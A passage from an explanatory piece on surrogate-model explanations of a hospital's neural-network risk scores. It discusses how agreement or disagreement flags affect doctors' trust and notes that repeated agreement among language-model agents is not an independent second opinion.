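Patients without a flag pose the opposite risk, because a doctor might take a matching tree as support for the network's score. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, who judged prices, similarly followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that its assessments from different kinds of data agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions, perhaps because nothing on the screen explained what it meant. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians not to count repeated agreement between language-model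 agents as a second opinion unless the later agent re-examines the evidence. A surrogate's agreement is even less of a second opinion, because its developers trained it to repeat the network's answer.

The flags may be more useful to the hospital's developers than to the doctor. When the ward switched to hourly checks, only the network's scores would have risen, and flags would have appeared for many patients at once. The developers would then have had a reason to look for a change in routine, though the doctor could not have learned from any single flag that this man was only in pain.
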